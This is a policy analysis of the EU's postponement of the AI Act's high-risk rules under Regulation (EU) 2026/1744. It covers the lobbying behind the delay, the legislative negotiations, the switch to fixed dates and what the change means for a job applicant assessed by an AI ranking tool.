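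It is not publicly known who pressed for the change. The *Financial Times* reported that the Commission was still discussing the draft internally and with national capitals. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 7 November the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said a "reflection" on delaying targeted parts of the Act was ongoing and no formal decision had been taken.

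The timing does not clearly point to a single cause. By the end of October, the chief executives, Meta and the trade associations had all made their demands, and CEN and CENELEC had set their target of late 2026. Both the lobbying and the bad news about the standards were known when a draft without a high-risk delay was circulating. Something may have changed in the following days. But the Commission had been considering a "stop the clock" proposal since at least September, so officials may instead have left the delay out of the working draft until their superiors had decided on it.

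The leaked draft shows that the Commission had considered much narrower relief. Late standards explain why it needed to do something about the high-risk rules, but they don't fully explain why it postponed them all. If pressure from companies and governments had an effect, it was most likely on that decision.

### Governments, Draghi and the United States

Some governments, as well as companies, asked for changes. In its October submission, Meta named Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia as governments that wanted simpler AI rules, which did not necessarily mean they wanted a pause. Germany sent its own position paper on 23 October, according to a Council of the EU document. France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, explicitly backed the postponement at a digital summit in Berlin shortly before the proposal, arguing that uncertainty about the Act was slowing innovation. Denmark later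 told the other governments that a "targeted extension of deadlines" should remain the omnibus's main objective.

These positions mattered because the Commission needed the Council's approval to change the dates. Governments also had their own reason to welcome more time, as many had failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. But their views were not entirely independent of industry's. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Google had lobbied the German government and Dot Europe had lobbied the Danish government, both on other parts of the package.

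In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. His 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness had strongly influenced the Commission's programme to simplify EU law, and both Meta and the chief executives cited him. His support made it easier to defend a delay as economic policy rather than a favour to US technology companies.

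The US government was also pressing the EU. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI. A senior EU official told the *Financial Times* that Brussels had been in contact with the Trump administration about changing its digital laws, including the AI Act. The newspaper also reported that officials were wary of provoking retaliation on trade or on support for Ukraine.

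Virkkunen denied that Brussels was responding to US pressure. She said the aim was to support European start-ups and smaller companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU Commission accused of massive rollback of digital protections*. The official's remark makes it hard to accept that US views played no part, but it doesn't show that they caused this particular delay.

The proposal's content gives some support to Virkkunen. Meta complained most strongly about the rules for general-purpose models, a field US companies lead, and the Commission did not postpone those rules. The high-risk rules affect a much wider group, including European makers of medical devices and recruitment software. US companies also sell high-risk systems, so they gained from the delay too. But if the main purpose had been to satisfy Washington or the largest US developers, the general-purpose rules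 would have been the more obvious ones to postpone.

A government does nothing improper when it changes a law after those who must obey it explain why they can't do so in time. The Commission needed to hear from companies to learn what it would cost to comply without standards. The objection to the lobbying is stronger if the Commission heard much more from companies than from the people the rules protect, such as job applicants and borrowers.

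### Who answered the consultations

The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence in autumn 2025, and another 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized companies. Opponents of the delay also took part. The civil liberties organisation Liberties argued in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) that calls to stop the clock "must be rejected out of hand". ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in standard-setting, devoted its reply to the possible postponement.

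The totals are a poor guide to how many people or companies wanted a delay. The call also covered data, privacy and cybersecurity rules, so a response did not necessarily mention the AI Act. Some companies could also make their case more than once. Meta, for example, sent its own submission and belongs to CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, which each sent one too. Smaller companies had a separate hearing through the panel, but they too might have to comply with the rules. Job applicants, patients and others whom a high-risk system might harm had no comparable panel, so their interests reached the Commission mainly through organisations such as Liberties and ANEC.

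## What became law, and what does the delay change?

Parliament and the Council kept the delay but dropped its link to standards. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These were the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so companies got the full delay without the risk of an earlier start. Until then, people these systems assess have to rely mainly on data protection and equality law. Those laws let them challenge a decision but rarely require anyone to test the system beforehand.

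### From proposal to law

The amendments had to be in force before the original start date of 2 August 2026. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March. Both wanted fixed dates, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so neither supported the Commission's mechanism when their negotiations began.

Talks collapsed on 28 April over a different question, the overlap between the AI Act and EU product safety law. Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May after about nine hours of talks, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Parliament had wanted to take all the product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The compromise did this only for machinery. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into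 EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its announcement. The Council adopted it on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the old rules would have started. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Finland had asked for companies to have notice "well before August 2026". Companies knew the agreed dates from May but could not be certain of them until the summer.

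### Fixed dates instead of a link to standards

The main reason for the change was legal certainty. Ireland told the other governments that it preferred "fixed predictable timeline extensions" and considered them essential for everyone affected. Denmark also supported definitive deadlines.

A table comparing the negotiating texts, dated the day after the deal, shows that the Council and Parliament both rewrote the recital on the delay. Both deleted the passage that made the start of the rules depend on compliance support. The Council added that timely guidance, standards and common specifications were important for compliance and applying the rules evenly across the EU. Parliament added that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time" to avoid further delays. Recital 40 of the final law contains both additions.

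The law therefore no longer makes anything conditional on the availability of standards. The Commission's task of making them available appears only in a recital, but a few articles go further. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The postponement also does not apply to its duty to publish guidelines on high-risk classification. Denmark had complained that an earlier draft delayed guidance along with the rules, and wanted the guidance at least six months before the rules began. The September deadline leaves providers of Annex III systems only three months before their rules begin.

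Fixed dates are easier to plan for, because a provider knows when its product must comply and can set its budget and release schedule accordingly. The drawback is that the rules can't start early if the support is ready early, but the extra delay is probably small. On the standards bodies' schedule, the last standards could gain legal effect at the end of March 2027. If the Commission had then found the support adequate on 31 March, the Annex III rules would have started under its proposal on 30 September 2027 and the Annex I rules on 31 March 2028, about two and four months before their respective fixed dates. The difference would have been larger only if the Commission had acted sooner, for example on the basis of guidelines alone.

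Under the new design, the Commission also no longer decides when the rules apply. It cannot delay them by finishing its own guidelines late, or bring them forward by declaring incomplete support adequate.

If the standards stay late, however, the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027 under both designs, and companies have to comply without a presumption of conformity unless the Commission adopts common specifications. Neither design makes the start depend on whether national authorities are in place. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers missing authorities a bigger problem than missing standards, because the Act legally requires an enforcement structure in each member state.

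Fixed dates seem the better choice. They probably delay protection by a few months, but they remove a decision for which the Commission had no clear test. One drawback is that companies now know the last day on which they can launch a product and still benefit from the exemption for existing systems.

### Other dates in the regulation

Generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated, two months less than the Commission had proposed. On 2 December, new bans also took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Member states have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies can develop and test AI systems. Lawmakers did not postpone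 the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, or the AI Office's enforcement powers, which started on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley (2026). The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities did not change, although Cooley lists it as new.

### One job applicant in March 2027

For example, a woman applies for a job at a private company in March 2027. A tool ranks 200 CVs and places hers 45th. The recruiter reads the first 20 and rejects the rest.

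Whether the delay affects her depends on the tool's age. Even under the original timetable, the exemption for existing systems would have covered a tool sold before 2 August 2026. She loses protection only if the tool is newer (first sold in October 2026, for example) or the provider has since redesigned it.

| Her question | Under the original AI Act timetable | Under the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company use AI to assess me? | The employer must tell her | Data protection law requires the employer to explain how it uses her data |
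| Did anyone check the tool for bias? | The provider must examine its data for bias and test its accuracy | The employer may have to assess data protection risks; the provider has no AI Act duty to test |
| Did a competent person oversee it? | The employer must assign trained staff | A right to human intervention may apply if the decision was fully automated |
| Why was I rejected? | She can ask the employer to explain the tool's role | She can ask about the logic of a fully automated decision |
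| Can I sue for discrimination? | Yes, under equality law | Yes, under equality law |

She probably can't rely on the AI Act's right to an explanation. That right comes from Article 86, which is outside the three postponed sections and so formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them has been postponed. The exemption for existing systems also covers employers that use them.

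Parts of the AI Act do protect job applicants. Since February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. Employers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This duty is weaker than the original one but stronger than what the Commission had proposed to keep.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, may give her more protection. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, she can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. The company might argue that a recruiter made the decision, but the recruiter never opened her CV. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can be an automated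 decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A court might apply the same reasoning to a CV ranking.

The other proposal in the Commission's digital package could also weaken this protection, because it would change the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Naranjo and Day (2026) warn in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* that the change could reduce people's right to object to decisions made by machines, including those on job applications.

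Equality law applies in full. EU law bans discrimination in recruitment on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age, whether a person or a program ranks the applicants. If an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

She will have difficulty getting those facts. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information can count as evidence. She can't see from her own rejection how the tool ranked women and men overall. The postponed duties would have required the provider to look for such patterns and document its work. An equality body can ask for AI Act documents through the authority that supervises the market, but during the delay the provider may not have had to write any.

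A responsible provider can still run these tests. The 2026 regulation makes this easier by letting providers and employers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the change does not oblige anyone to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out.

The gap may not close in December 2027 because of the exemption for existing systems. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) warned in April, before the deal, that some of the most sensitive systems could remain permanently outside the Act's oversight.

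### Civil society's objections

Naranjo and Day, writing for Liberties, object that the delay lets high-risk systems operate without adequate safeguards for longer, exposing people to errors, bias and discrimination. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), calls the delay the most consequential change in the package and criticises the lack of a proper impact assessment. EDRi (2026) goes further, arguing that Parliament and the Council should not have agreed to any of the package, because it reopened key parts of the Act before they had started to apply.

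Lawmakers sided with the critics and rejected the Commission's plan to let providers skip registration when they judge a system on the Annex III list not to be high-risk. These providers still have to enter the system in the public EU database, although with less information than before. Journalists and researchers can therefore see which companies have declared their systems exempt.

The deal's supporters deny that it sacrifices protection. The Commission said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* that the deal preserves the Act's benefits for safety and fundamental rights. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in Parliament's statement on the deal that the new bans gave authorities the tools to act against systems that compromise human dignity. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by nine organisations, acknowledges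 that the harms behind the bans are "real and severe". But it objects that the bans distract from the delay, and that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

AlgorithmWatch is right that the bans can't make up for the delay, since they protect different people from different harms. A better defence of the delay is that the original timetable might not have helped the job applicant much. In March 2027, the provider could still have lacked a standard for testing its tool, and her country might have had no working authority to check the result.

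Missing standards are a reason to give providers until December 2027 to comply, but not a reason for the wider exemption, under which a tool first sold in October 2026 stays exempt even once the standards exist. Supporters of the exemption can argue that companies shouldn't have to rebuild products that were lawful when they went on sale. That argument is reasonable for old products but weaker for a tool launched more than two years after the AI Act became law.

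### Those who wanted more than a delay

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also criticises the reform in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, its problems lie in its design, which a later start date does not change. For example, the standards are meant to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless in another. She concludes that the reform prolongs the uncertainty.

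This is too sweeping, because some of the uncertainty came from unfinished work that can be completed with more time. Six weeks after her article, the first harmonised standard gained legal effect. Lawmakers also told the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product law together, which could help companies that must comply with both.

It is harder to answer her argument that too few notified bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. Under recital 18 of the new regulation, bodies already approved under product law may, as a stopgap and under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the Annex I rules start. The stopgap can help manufacturers that seek an early assessment, but those that wait until the last few months will need a body approved under the AI Act itself.

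Business groups welcomed the extra time but little else in the deal. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance complained that the deal leaves substantial legal uncertainty and simplifies little beyond the delay and the change for machinery. The financial lobby group AFME got the fixed date it had asked for, at least for Annex III uses such as credit scoring.

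Raposo and the business groups want changes to the requirements themselves, which civil society groups fear will come next. Naranjo and Day expect the deal to encourage more calls to reduce both burdens on companies and safeguards for people. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, takes the milder view that the reform has given Europe time, and that its value depends on whether Brussels uses that time to make the Act work for more than the best-resourced companies.

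### The timetable for any second delay

Moving the dates again would require another regulation. The first took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, which was fast for EU legislation. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by 27 March 2027 to change the start date for Annex III systems. The last standards may not gain legal effect until about then, so the Commission might have to decide whether to propose another delay before knowing whether companies need it.
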